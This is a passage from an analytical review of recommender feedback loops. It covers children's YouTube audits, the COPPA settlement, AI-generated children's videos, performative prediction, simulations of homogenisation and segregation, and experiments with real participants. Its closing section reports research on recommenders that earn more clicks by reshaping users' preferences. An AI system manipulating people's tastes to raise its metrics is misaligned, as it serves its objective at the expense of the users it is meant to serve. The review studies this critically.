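Bridle's searches found disturbing videos but could not show how often a child would encounter one. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues tried to measure this. They started from "Elsagate", a nickname for videos that put Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, Spider-Man and other familiar characters into violent or sexual scenes, often with an innocent thumbnail.

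### How often harmless videos led to disturbing ones

The team took search terms from two Reddit forums, one that tracked Elsagate videos and another that listed ordinary cartoons. They added random and popular videos, then followed YouTube's top ten recommendations from each video for up to three steps. They collected about 845,000 recommended videos this way.

Two of the researchers and one of 76 students then labelled each of about 5,000 videos. "Suitable" videos were harmless and made for children aged one to five. "Disturbing" videos targeted the same children but contained things like sexual hints, screams or frightening scenes. "Restricted" videos were unfit for under-17s but did not target toddlers, and "irrelevant" videos were harmless but of no interest to toddlers. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance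 and 1 is perfect agreement. Any video for toddlers that deserved a film rating of PG or above counted as disturbing, so many of the 929 videos with that label may be much milder than Bridle's example of the bloody dentist.

The team used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts videos into categories. It used each video's title, tags, thumbnail, statistics and a few details such as length, but not the footage. With four categories, it was right 64% of the time. When the team combined suitable and irrelevant videos as "appropriate", and disturbing and restricted ones as "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3%. Labelling every video appropriate would have been right 71.9% of the time. The classifier made mistakes partly because disturbing videos had the same characters and tags as harmless ones, which also makes them hard for parents to spot before playing them.

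Among the labelled Elsagate-related videos, the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones, a comparison Bridle's account does not include. This suggests that violence was not a very effective way to win views in this sample.

The researchers simulated a toddler clicking at random to estimate the chance of reaching an inappropriate video. The program searched for a term, picked one of the top ten results, then one of the videos recommended beside it, and continued for ten hops. It did this 100 times for each term. At least one inappropriate video turned up in 1.3% of the walks that started from cartoon forum terms, and in 3.5% of those that started from Elsagate terms with the inappropriate words removed. The researchers emphasize the higher risk in the paper's abstract and conclusion, but the lower figure is probably closer to the risk from an ordinary search for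 cartoons.

Both figures are probably too low, however, because the classifier missed many disturbing videos. The team inspected all 338 videos that the classifier flagged during the walks, and 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the 176,619 videos that it passed as appropriate, and 1.6% of those were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, ten times as many as it caught. If those were spread evenly, about 15% of ten-video walks would include at least one. A sample of 300 is too small for a precise estimate, but even a third of that miss rate would put the figure at about 5%.

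These rates measure exposure and don't show a feedback loop. Random clicks don't reflect a child's preferences, and the study did not test whether a child's clicks changed later recommendations. A real child who kept watching frightening videos might get more of them, while one who got upset and stopped might get fewer.

The study does offer some evidence against a steady slide towards worse videos. In the Elsagate-related set, about 3.3% of the recommendations beside inappropriate videos led to another inappropriate one, compared with 0.6% of those beside appropriate videos. So the inappropriate videos did cluster, but nearly 97% of the ways out of them led back to appropriate ones. The walks also found most of the inappropriate videos at the first hop and fewer later on. (All of this relies on the same leaky classifier.)

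### Removals and lost advertising

YouTube announced new measures in November 2017, the month Bridle's essay was published. Wright (2017) wrote in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had terminated more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos in one week under its rules on endangering children. YouTube also began to restrict videos with family characters and mature themes to logged-in adults. Since June, it had removed advertisements from 3 million videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively, and then from another 500,000.

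These measures affect different parts of the loop. Deleting a video leaves the recommender with fewer videos to draw on. An age restriction leaves the video up but keeps it from a child who is browsing without an adult's account. Removing advertisements leaves the video available to children but ends the uploader's payment. YouTube removed advertisements from far more videos than it deleted. That makes sense if most uploaders wanted money, but losing the payment would not deter trolls.

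Papadamou and colleagues checked their labelled videos in May 2019 and found that 20.5% of the disturbing ones were gone. 9.65% of the suitable ones were gone too, which suggests that uploaders had deleted some of the videos themselves. YouTube had age-restricted 6.9% of the disturbing videos that remained. The disturbing videos were 942 days old on average, so YouTube had had plenty of time to find them. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) checked the channels again in mid-2021 and found that only about 5% of the accounts with reported disturbing videos had no videos left. Some of this inaction may reflect disagreement rather than neglect, because YouTube had no rule against showing toddlers videos that merit a PG rating.

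### The 2019 settlement

The next big change came from a privacy case. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) bars online services from collecting personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had collected such information without consent. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, according to the FTC's *Google and YouTube Will Pay Record $170 Million* (2019).

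The other terms probably mattered more than the money, as Collins argued in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*, and some of them went beyond what the law required. Creators had to declare which videos were made for children. From January 2020, YouTube would treat anyone watching such a video as a child, whatever their age, stop showing personalised advertisements there, and turn off features such as comments and notifications. Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, warned in *An update on kids and data protection on YouTube* of "a significant business impact" on creators. She also promised $100 million over three years for original children's programmes.

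The settlement clearly affected creators' advertising income, because advertisers pay more for advertisements they can target. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in a working paper, *COPPAcalypse?*, that some creators had tried switching personalisation off beforehand and saw their advertising prices fall by 60 to 90%.

It is less clear how far the settlement affected personalised recommendations. The working paper states that YouTube stopped personalising search and recommendations for children's videos, but the abstract of the published version mentions only advertisements and features such as notifications and playlists. The difference matters for Bridle's loop because, without personalised recommendations, a child's replays could no longer shape that child's own feed, although they could still make a theme more popular with everyone.

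Johnson and colleagues studied 5,066 of the largest American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in children's channels with the change over the same period in channels that the settlement did not cover. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the settlement. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels produced 18% less content after the settlement and lost 20% of their views. The proportion of original material fell by 9%, the use of hand-written captions by 28% and viewers' ratings by 9%.

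In the working paper, smaller channels cut back the most. Channels that had made videos for both children and other audiences shifted away from children's videos, which fell by 36% as a share of their output. Views became more concentrated on the largest channels, possibly because YouTube had become worse at matching children with obscure videos they might like.

This is much better evidence that money drives production than anything in Bridle's account. Creators made fewer videos, but they also recycled more of their old material, since a compilation costs less than a new episode. The problem with cutting pay for every children's video, good or bad, is that it favours whoever can produce most cheaply.

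I see two reasons for caution about the numbers. YouTube changed the advertisements and the features together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Schools also closed for the pandemic in 2020, which may have changed children's viewing in ways that it did not change adults'.

The arrangement also relies on creators to label their own videos, even though the label costs them money. Mondaq reports that the FTC later reached a $10 million settlement with Disney over allegations that the company had failed to label its children's videos correctly.

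### Thousands of copies from one person

Generative AI has since made new videos almost as cheap to make as recycled ones. A language model can write the script, other models can generate the pictures, voices and music, and a program can upload the result. Zhang's *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the Spanish newspaper *El País* found a YouTube account that makes road-safety cartoons. In one of them, two children cross a road and one turns into a balloon and floats away. The account opened in April 2025 and had posted more than 4,000 videos about a year later, or roughly ten a day. Bounce Patrol, the Australian group that Bridle described, posted about one a week.

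Lower production costs change the loop by reducing the number of views a video needs to break even. At the 0.65 cents a view that Bridle used as a benchmark, a video that costs $1,000 to make needs about 154,000 views, so its maker has to choose a theme with some care. A video that costs $1 needs only about 154 views, so its maker can try every popular character with every popular song, let most of the videos fail, and copy whichever ones the recommender promotes. Zhang describes accounts that do this with thumbnails, characters and scenes. The actual rate for children's videos is uncertain, and YouTube pays only channels above a certain size, but neither point changes the comparison much.

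A modest cut in pay would therefore do little to stop such a producer. Even halving the rate raises the break-even point of the $1 video to only 308 views. The 18% drop that followed the 2019 settlement came from people with substantial production costs, so it's a poor guide to how these producers would react.

Some channels that post AI videos for children also post tutorials on how to mass-produce them for profit, according to a 2025 study that Zhang cites. Not everyone who makes these videos is cynical. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who now makes animated AI videos for children full time, told the *New York Times* that she was following a model that children's television had used for years.

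Her account comes from an investigation that The Star republished as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). Over several weeks, reporters watched popular children's channels such as CoComelon and Ms Rachel, then scrolled through the Shorts (brief vertical videos) that YouTube recommended, in 15-minute sessions. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos and identified AI-generated ones using YouTube's own labels, visible errors and a detection program. In one session, after a CoComelon song, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images.

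The 40% figure is easy to misuse because it comes from a single session. The article gives no average for the others, so this session may be one of the worst. It does show that a few minutes of ordinary nursery songs could lead to a feed with a large share of AI-generated video. Like the random walks of 2019, it measures what YouTube offered to an adult behaving somewhat like a child.

The broader figures cover videos for all audiences. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, found that about 20% of the videos YouTube showed to a new account were "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated material. On TikTok the share was 59%, as Southern (2026) reported in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. Kapwing also identified 278 popular YouTube channels that posted only AI slop. Zhang reports that these channels have 63 billion views in total and earn an estimated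 total of more than $100 million a year. That is an average of about $360,000 per channel, though a few large channels probably earn most of the money. Many of the channels target children, but Kapwing's totals don't separate them out, so we can't use them to estimate how many AI videos for children exist or how much those videos earn.

### What YouTube will pay for in 2026

YouTube now has standards for children's videos that closely match Bridle's examples. *Best practices for kids & family content* classes a video as low quality if it strings together popular keywords, puts familiar characters in inappropriate situations, uses unboxing to encourage children to buy things, or only pretends to be educational. It adds that videos that make no sense are often the result of "mass production or autogeneration". YouTube recommends high-quality children's videos more, and channels that focus on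 low-quality ones may lose monetization. So YouTube's claim that its system does not favor any type of video is not true of children's videos.

Under further payment rules that took effect on 16 July 2026, YouTube refuses to pay channels whose videos feel interchangeable, or that stitch together unrelated AI clips to shock or surprise. The rules do not ban AI-generated videos, as TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) points out. If YouTube applied them consistently, they would have a much larger effect than a lower rate, because a producer who earns nothing can't break even at any number of views.

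I doubt that YouTube can apply its rules consistently. Its reviewers can't check every video, so they may look mainly at a channel's theme and its newest and most viewed uploads. When the *New York Times* asked about five channels, YouTube suspended payments to all five and blocked them from YouTube Kids, its separate app for children. Evidently the rules already covered those channels, but YouTube hadn't enforced them until the newspaper asked.

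The rules are also poorly suited to videos for toddlers. One of them excludes videos that put characters "in the same situation over and over again with the same outcome", but much well-made television for two-year-olds does this too. Experts told the newspaper that deliberate repetition can help small children remember things. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the repetition has a purpose, which is much harder than spotting it.

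YouTube has also acted to limit supply. It terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, but people who make videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. In December 2026 the company restricted payments for AI-generated music, as Flynn (2026) reported in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*.

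Parents have fewer options. YouTube requires creators to label AI-generated videos only if a viewer could mistake them for reality, so cartoons need no label. Users also could not block AI-generated videos as of November 2026, according to Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*. In April, the campaign group Fairplay organised an open letter asking YouTube to keep such videos off its children's platform. The signatories included 135 organisations, such as the American Federation of Teachers, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026). A ban would directly change what children see, but YouTube would first have to recognise the videos. Researchers are working on that. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) presents a system that gathers evidence about a video over several rounds of questions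 and sorts the risks into 26 types.

### Effects on children

None of the audits and market studies above observed children. Papadamou and colleagues simulated a toddler, Kapwing and the reporters used test accounts or their own viewing, and Johnson and colleagues analysed channels. These studies can show changes in what gets made and what YouTube offers and, in the case of the settlement, in total viewing. They can't show whether any child's preferences changed.

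The concerns about development come mostly from what psychologists know about how small children learn. Preschoolers work out how balls roll and where animals come from partly by watching, so a video of a wolf cub hatching from an egg could teach them something false. McCall Booth, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, suggests that children raised on such videos may later find it harder to recognise fakes. These predictions are reasonable, but the *New York Times* noted that few studies had yet examined how even ordinary short videos affect young children. Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies in kids* (2026) reports a study that warns of more serious harm, but only as a possibility. To show an actual decline, researchers would have to compare children who watched these videos with similar children who did not.

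Effects on children's preferences should be easier to test than effects on their development. With parents' consent, researchers could randomly assign children to watch either AI-generated or human-made cartoons for a few weeks, and let them choose between the two kinds before and after. Making both kinds equally easy to pick each time would rule out a change in what the feed offered as the cause of any shift in the children's choices.

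## Simulated and laboratory loops

None of the studies of children's YouTube followed the whole loop, and researchers who want to observe one usually have to build it. In a simulation, they can run the same users with and without retraining the recommender, and they know what each user wants because they set those preferences in advance. They also have to choose how users behave, and some of the results below depend more on that choice than on the recommender.

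### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the basic mathematics in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in a survey. When a recommender predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it and so helps make the prediction true. When a traffic app predicts a clear road, it sends drivers there, and the added traffic helps make the prediction false.

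Perdomo and colleagues write retraining as a rule for getting from one model to the next:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the model's settings in round t, and D(θₜ) for the data that people produce while that model is running. The loss measures the model's errors. Each new model changes the data for the next one, whereas textbook machine learning treats D as fixed.

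A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues translates easily into videos, here with invented numbers. Take two equal groups of viewers, fans of some kind of video and everyone else. Without the recommender's influence, fans watch 70% of these videos and the others watch 30%. The recommender gives videos with higher predictions better positions, so each percentage point above 50% in the prediction for fans raises their watch rate by 0.2 points. Each point below 50% in the prediction for the others lowers their rate by the same amount. If the first model predicts 50% for everyone, fans watch 70%. The retrained model predicts 70%, and fans now watch 74%. The next model predicts 74%, and fans watch 74.8%. The prediction and the watch rate soon converge at 75%. Retraining then no longer changes the model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable.

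The stable model's predictions exactly match the behavior of viewers it has already influenced, but it isn't the most accurate model available. A model that predicted 83.3% for fans would push their actual rate to 76.7%. That prediction would be nearly seven points too high, but the model's average squared error would be 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model, because people who nearly always or nearly never watch are easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this model, since each round only fits the data that the last model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve accuracy, learning (fitting people as they are) and steering (making them more predictable).

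For losses of a suitable shape, retraining is certain to settle if εβ/γ is less than 1. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. β limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best settings. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. Roughly, retraining settles when people react mildly to the model. The large neural networks in current recommenders generally don't have losses of the required shape, so the theorem is a useful guide but doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle.

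If people react too sharply to predictions, there may be no prediction that stays accurate once they react to it. Suppose a road jams whenever the app predicts that it will be less than half full, and empties otherwise. An app that retrains on the previous day's traffic will alternate forever between predicting a jam and predicting an empty road.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this with a simple example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. With one choice of their constants, a model with setting θ has a loss of −0.25θ² after people have reacted to it. If θ can range from −1 to 1, the loss is lowest at the two ends and highest at 0. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then to 0.56, and on toward 0, while its loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 and then to −0.08. Each new model is the best possible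 fit to the latest data, but it does worse than the previous model once people react to it.

"Worst" here means worst at whatever the company chose to minimise. The theory has no separate term for whether viewers are better off. The basic version also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been running, so a viewer who has seen only cooking videos for a year would respond exactly as they did on the first day.

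### A hundred simulated users

Simulations can keep a separate record of users' interests. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each of 100 rounds. An item's utility, or value, to a user depended on how well its attributes matched that user's tastes. In each round, every user chose one item they had not had before, based on how good it looked and how high it was in the list. For a user to choose the tenth item over the first, it had to look more than six times as good.

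The team compared six recommenders:

- Popularity gave everyone the same list, with the most-chosen items first.
- Content filtering matched the attributes of items to those a user had gone for before.
- Matrix factorisation inferred hidden patterns of taste from who had chosen what.
- Social filtering relied on the choices of connected users.
- A random recommender shuffled the items.
- An "ideal" one ranked them by the user's true utility, which no real system knows.

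Each ran in two ways. In the first, users saw random new items for 50 rounds, the recommender trained once, and 50 more rounds followed. In the second, the random phase lasted ten rounds, and the recommender then retrained every round on data its own lists had shaped.

To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. They then calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. If two users each chose 20 items and had five in common, their score would be 5/35, or 0.14. Similar people should overlap somewhat, so the team subtracted the same pair's score under the ideal recommender.

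When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back towards it. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most under the popularity recommender and least under content filtering, with the other two in between. Because the simulation held tastes fixed, only users' behaviour changed.

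The "decreases utility" in the title is relative to an ideal recommender that knows everyone's tastes perfectly. Users who had converged most on their nearest neighbour generally got less utility compared with that ideal. Convergence may have pulled them towards things they liked less, or the recommender may have misjudged people with unusual tastes, causing both the convergence and the loss. In either case, falling short of the ideal doesn't mean users are worse off than they would be with no recommender.

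The two training schedules also differ in more than retraining. The single-training runs include 40 more rounds of random lists, which keep users' histories dissimilar, and afterwards the system recommends only items from that early phase. These differences probably explain some of the gap between the schedules' results.

One replication has reproduced the main pattern. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) wrote their own version of the simulation from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials of each recommender instead of ten. Their curves did not match the originals exactly, but repeated training again homogenised users much more than single training did. A programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the pattern. The replication can't show that the original assumptions were realistic, because it used the same ones.

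Chaney and colleagues also point out a problem with judging a new recommender by how well it predicts past choices, as developers often do. If an older recommender influenced those choices, the test favours new systems that resemble the old one. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data to account for that influence both raised utility and reduced homogenisation.

### Individual and collective diversity

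Users can become more alike while each of them consumes a wider range of things. For example, 100 listeners might each play only one artist, a different one for each listener, until a recommender leads them all to give half their plays to the same hit singer. Each listener then hears two artists instead of one, but the hit singer gets half of all plays. Researchers call this combination of rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity the diversity paradox.

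*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated the feedback loop between users and recommenders, starting from real records. The records covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and 366 users of the music service Last.fm and 9,254 artists. Simulated users made as many choices each day as the real people had. Each choice came from the recommender's top 20 with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise the user chose independently. The team tested eight recommenders at five adoption rates from 0 to 1, retraining the recommenders monthly over two simulated years.

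The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to one item. On Last.fm, individual listeners' consumption became clearly more even as adoption rose. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was mild, but overall demand became much more concentrated. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient for overall demand rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. With the same recommender, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

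Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each adoption rate over time and found an apparently opposite result for individuals, whose consumption became less even month after month. Higher adoption meant a more even starting point, but evenness then declined similarly at every rate. They conclude that the individual gains in the first comparison are "illusory".

That conclusion goes too far. The decline happened at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody takes a recommendation and retraining can't affect anyone. A likelier cause is that the simulation builds repetition into the choices people make for themselves. It fills 40% of their options with generally popular items, 40% with things they have bought or played before, and only 20% with unfamiliar ones. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same date, and on Last.fm that comparison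 favours the recommender even after two years.

The Gini coefficient also ignores how many different things people consume, measuring only how evenly they divide their attention among them. Under SpectralCF, Last.fm listeners mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew, which is a limited form of diversity. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to earlier choices, brought new listeners to obscure artists. The two recommenders can look alike on the individual measure even though only ItemKNN helps people discover music.

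### Restaurants in four cities

Songs don't run out when many people play them, and one listener's choice doesn't change the company another listener keeps. Restaurants are different on both counts. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated recommendations of places to eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took phone location records from late 2016 and early 2017 and simulated 4,000 residents in each area, or 8,000 in Chicago, with equal numbers from four income groups. (Each resident's income group is that of their neighbourhood.)

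The residents kept their real schedules, and only the choice of venue on food trips changed. For each trip, the system listed the 20 highest-ranked venues within a realistic distance that still had room. A venue was full for the week once it reached one and a half times its real number of visits. The system retrained every week on the previous four months, for about three years. In a control version, it trained only once, on the real visits.

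At the end of the simulation, 21% to 71% of venues had no visitors, depending on the city and algorithm, compared with 5% to 30% in the control. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss. A venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, so the system stops recommending it and simulated users can't find it again. Like the two-topic feed described earlier, the system counts visits but doesn't adjust for how often it recommended each venue.

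The algorithms behave differently in the results for Boston. An algorithm gets a higher accuracy score when it puts the places people visited nearer the top of its ranking.

| Algorithm | What it ranks venues by | Accuracy | Income segregation | Unvisited, weekly retraining | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
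| ItemKNN | Similarity to places the resident has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| UserKNN | Visits by similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Markov | Where everyone goes next from a similar place | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

Segregation here measures the income mix of the people someone shares restaurants with, weighted by time. It is two thirds of the total distance between the four income groups' actual shares and an even 25% each, so it ranges from 0 (perfect mixing) to 1 (a person meets only one group). Someone whose company is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from the four groups scores 0.27. Boston's real score was 0.291. UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm in every city, raised segregation 15% to 21% above its real level, and about three quarters of that increase came from retraining. The algorithm is accurate because people tend to return to familiar places, and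 it then keeps sending them there. The score for Boston's poorest group, already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

Less segregation didn't mean that more restaurants survived. UserKNN mixed incomes by sending people to the same places, so residents' visits overlapped several times as much as in reality, and it left the most venues empty in all four cities. Losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with, and somewhat heavier in poorer ones. Homogenisation, which appears as a harm in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, is partly what brings rich and poor together here.

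Weng and colleagues also tried giving less-visited venues a bonus in the ranking. In Boston, bonuses that lowered an algorithm's accuracy by no more than 15% cut the number of empty venues by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three of the four algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth, Markov. A company that tested the bonus only on past visits would see the drop in accuracy but not the benefits, which appear only after people begin to follow the new rankings.

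A venue left empty in the simulation would not necessarily close, because the sample is a fraction of each city's population and tens or hundreds of thousands of other people in the data kept making their real visits. These four algorithms left at least a fifth of venues unvisited, but other methods left fewer. In Boston, a neural network called LightGCN left 17.8% unvisited, and choosing at random among nearby places left 3%.

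### How much depends on the assumed user

The main version of the restaurant simulation assumes that residents follow the recommendations on every food trip for three years, which nobody does. When Weng and colleagues let Boston's residents ignore some recommendations, fewer venues went unvisited, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption. The order of the algorithms from most to least segregating is a much safer finding than any of the percentages, because it held at every adoption rate and venue capacity they tried.

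Chaney and colleagues' users were also oddly well informed. On average they could foresee 98% of an item's utility before choosing it, so they hardly needed recommendations to tell them what was good, and the lists influenced them almost entirely through position. Users who knew less might have gained more from a good list, or been easier to mislead. Unlike Barlacchi and colleagues' users, who were built to repeat themselves, they also never chose the same item twice, so the simulation could not represent a toddler replaying an egg video.

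Different assumptions or measures can reverse a result. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulations of recommenders and similar systems and found very little consistency in what they measured. Each study of "filter bubbles" defined the term differently. Field evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Weng and colleagues note that individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell in several simulations, but a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse.

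All three simulations either keep users' tastes fixed or include them only implicitly in a rule for choosing, although other models let preferences change. We can't learn from these simulations how often real loops make people more alike, because the simulated users only follow the rules programmed into them.

### Loops with real people

Music Lab studied real listeners instead of assuming how users behave. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs they didn't know. Some participants saw no information about what others had chosen. The rest were split among several separate copies of the market and saw how often earlier participants in their own copy had downloaded each song.

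The experiment used a download counter rather than a personalised recommender, but the loop was complete, since downloads changed the displayed counts and the counts changed later downloads. Popular songs became more popular than they did without the counts, and it became harder to predict which songs these would be. Both effects grew when the researchers made the popularity information more influential. Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

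The separate copies make this persuasive. People were assigned to them at random, so the audiences had similar tastes on average, yet the same song could succeed in one copy and fail in another. Someone who saw only one chart could easily have mistaken the effect of chance early downloads for evidence of what people like.

A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity ranking of songs shown to an audience drawn from 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. But the market as a whole did not come to match the inverted ranking, so the loop could not make people accept just any ranking.

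Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, later used the Music Lab data to test a method for detecting such influence after the fact. Using only the finished table of users and songs, the method correctly gave a higher score to the half of the experiment with stronger social influence (0.151) than to the half with weaker influence (0.107). Netflix's film ratings scored 0.27, and the largest set from the film site MovieLens scored 0.38. However, Sinha and colleagues say that separating true preferences from a system's influence is impossible without strong assumptions. Theirs include a specific model of the recommender and a limit on how much it can dominate people's ratings, so the method would be least reliable if a loop had taken over completely.

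Downloads are a behaviour, but Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to measuring a change in the person. In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, they trained an algorithm on slightly biased human judgements. The algorithm exaggerated the bias, and new participants who then interacted with it became more biased themselves.

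People who interacted with other people showed significantly less of this amplification. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference to the algorithms exaggerating the bias in their training data and to people perceiving AI systems differently from how they perceive other people. The simulations above don't include the second cause, since they give a recommendation the same weight whatever its apparent source.

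The participants were making judgements rather than expressing tastes, and a person can misjudge something without coming to like it. But they were often unaware of the influence, which is a problem for any study that relies on asking users whether a feed has changed them.

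## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

The simulated users in the last section mostly had fixed tastes, so a recommender could do well only by serving or steering people with the tastes they already had. When tastes can change, it can also do well by making people click more or become easier to predict. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers ask for more clicks and training keeps whatever settings produce them. A click counts the same whether the viewer already wanted the video or came to want it after a month of recommendations.

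A system can gain this way only if its recommendations change what people want and its training responds to that change. Most of the research on these two conditions uses mathematical models and simulated users. Such research can show when the incentive exists and whether a learning algorithm would find it, but not how often real feeds change what their users want.

### Tastes that run away

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. Each coordinate might stand for a genre. To get the person's affinity for an item, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results, which gives a number between −1 and 1. After each recommendation, taste changes by this rule:

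new preference = old preference + η × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

The step size η sets how impressionable the person is. For example, someone with preference (0.8, 0.6) likes comedy a little more than drama and has an affinity of 0.8 for a pure comedy at (1, 0). If η is 0.5, showing them that comedy adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first coordinate, giving (1.2, 0.6). That arrow is about 1.34 long, and dividing by its length gives (0.89, 0.45). Their affinity for the comedy has risen from 0.8 to 0.89, and four more showings would take it above 0.99.

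A person who dislikes the item moves away from it instead. Someone at (−0.8, 0.6) would go to (−0.89, 0.45) after the same comedy. This differs from the mere-exposure model described earlier, in which people grow to like everything they see.

Under this rule, a system can get high ratings just by finding something the person likes slightly and showing it repeatedly. With η at 0.5, ten showings raise an affinity of 0.1 to about 0.985. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect affinity stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a recommender learned its users' preferences accurately, since a crude one that kept showing each user the first thing they slightly liked would also get them.

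If there are fewer items than people, the tastes of everyone near a given item drift to the same point. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". It resembles the homogenisation in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, except that here the tastes themselves converge.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) asked when a person's interest in an item would grow or shrink without limit. In their simulation, the more interested a person is in an item, the more likely they are to click on it. A click changes their interest by a small amount, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The amount varies between items, and for some it is negative, so clicking makes the person less interested.

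They prove that interest diverges permanently if the steps have a limited size and interest, once high or low enough, tends to keep moving outwards. They also define a weaker kind of "degeneracy", which requires little more than some chance of moving outwards. Meeting this weaker condition is not alarming, because even a taste that usually returns to normal meets it. Over unlimited time, a long enough run of chance clicks will move such a taste any distance.

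The paper compares five recommenders. One picked five items at random each round. Two were standard learning algorithms that balance known favourites against less-tried items. The fourth had exact data on the person's current interests, and the fifth had data on how fast interest in each item would grow. All except the random one soon narrowed the feed to the five items with the strongest pull. The recommender with the growth rates narrowed it fastest and collected the most clicks in the long run, so in this model the most successful recommender is also the one that changes its user most.

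Trying out items at random is a common remedy for a narrow feed, but Jiang and colleagues found that it can make the problem worse by helping the system discover which items attract users most. They prefer steadily adding new items to the catalogue and limiting how often anyone sees each one. YouTube's catalogue does keep growing, but their model treats interest in each item as separate, and new surprise-egg videos would not help a child whose liking for surprise eggs in general was growing.

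Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, dropped the assumption that items are separate and modelled matrix factorisation, in which a reaction to one item also changes the predictions for similar ones. In their model, users like an item more than predicted when the prediction is favourable, and less than predicted when it is unfavourable. The gap is widest for moderate opinions. For example, a user of medium sensitivity has about an 83% chance of liking an item when the system predicts 67%. The system learns from the extra likes and raises its prediction, and the true chance then rises above the new prediction.

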